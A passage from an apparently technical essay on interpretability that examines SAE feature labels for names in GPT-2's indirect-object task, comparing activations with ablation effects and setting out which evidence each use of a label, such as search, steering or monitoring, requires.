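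$$\Delta = \text{score}(\text{Mary}) - \text{score}(\text{Tom}),$$

which is the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" against "Tom".

An SAE trained on 2,000 such sentences had at least one feature for each of the 16 names used. These features' activations averaged 30 to 52 when their name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name. Anyone looking at the strongest examples of Mary's feature would probably label it "Mary is the answer".

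Removing a name's feature lowered $\Delta$ by an average of 0.67 on sentences where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. The feature therefore has the effect its label suggests, but only a small one. With a typical $\Delta$ of 3.71, the right name is about 41 times as likely as the wrong one, and a drop of 0.67 leaves it about 21 times as likely.

When Munigety removed fifteen of these features at once, GPT-2 still chose the right name 98% of the time. Munigety concludes that the model has several ways to find the answer. But removing fifteen features is less drastic than it sounds, because each one matters mainly for its own name. If ten features each lower $\Delta$ by 0.67 on a sixteenth of the sentences, the average drop should be

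$$\frac{10}{16}\times 0.67 = 0.42,$$

and the drop with ten features removed was 0.39. In most sentences, the model lost about one relevant feature. The experiment shows that the model can find a name without that name's feature, but not how it would cope without several features for the same name.

Munigety also reports that the most selective features had smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across ten features. With so few features, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. The measured effects also varied between tests. Removing the feature for "Sid", the most selective of the ten, had an effect of 0.34 in this comparison and 0.85 in the baseline for a later one.

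The later comparison tested whether the features still had their effects when the wording changed. Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". The features still fired strongly, with average activations of 27 to 44, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An attention head that earlier research had linked to this task kept nearly all of its effect. The labels still described when the features fired, but the features affected the answer less.

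### Which uses need which evidence

A label only has to be right about the part of the feature's behavior that someone wants to use.

| Use | What the label must get right | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding texts about a topic | When the feature fires | Precision and recall on ordinary text and close negatives |
| Explaining an activation | What in the text caused it | Deleting, inserting and replacing words |
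| Steering the model | What amplifying the feature does | Comparing the output with that from other amplified features |
| Explaining or preventing a behavior | Whether the behavior depends on the feature | Removing the feature in varied contexts |

The feature that fires on business competition and promotes writing about war could help someone search for articles about rival companies. The search would work even if the feature had no effect on the model's output. But the feature would be a poor choice for making a model write about rival companies.

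Amplifying a feature shows what effects it can have, often at a strength it never reaches in ordinary text, whereas removing it shows how much the model depends on it at its normal strength. A feature can have a dramatic effect when amplified but little effect when removed, because other features carry the same information.

Munigety's features seem well suited to monitoring a model, which requires reliable activations. They perfectly separated sentences where their name was the answer from sentences where the name was absent, even after the wording changed. This was an easy test, since a feature that fired on any mention of "Mary" would also have passed. Sentences where Mary is the repeated name, not the answer, would be better negatives. A monitor also has to fire whenever the behavior occurs. If the model can output "Mary" without using Mary's feature, a monitor that watches only that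 feature could miss it.
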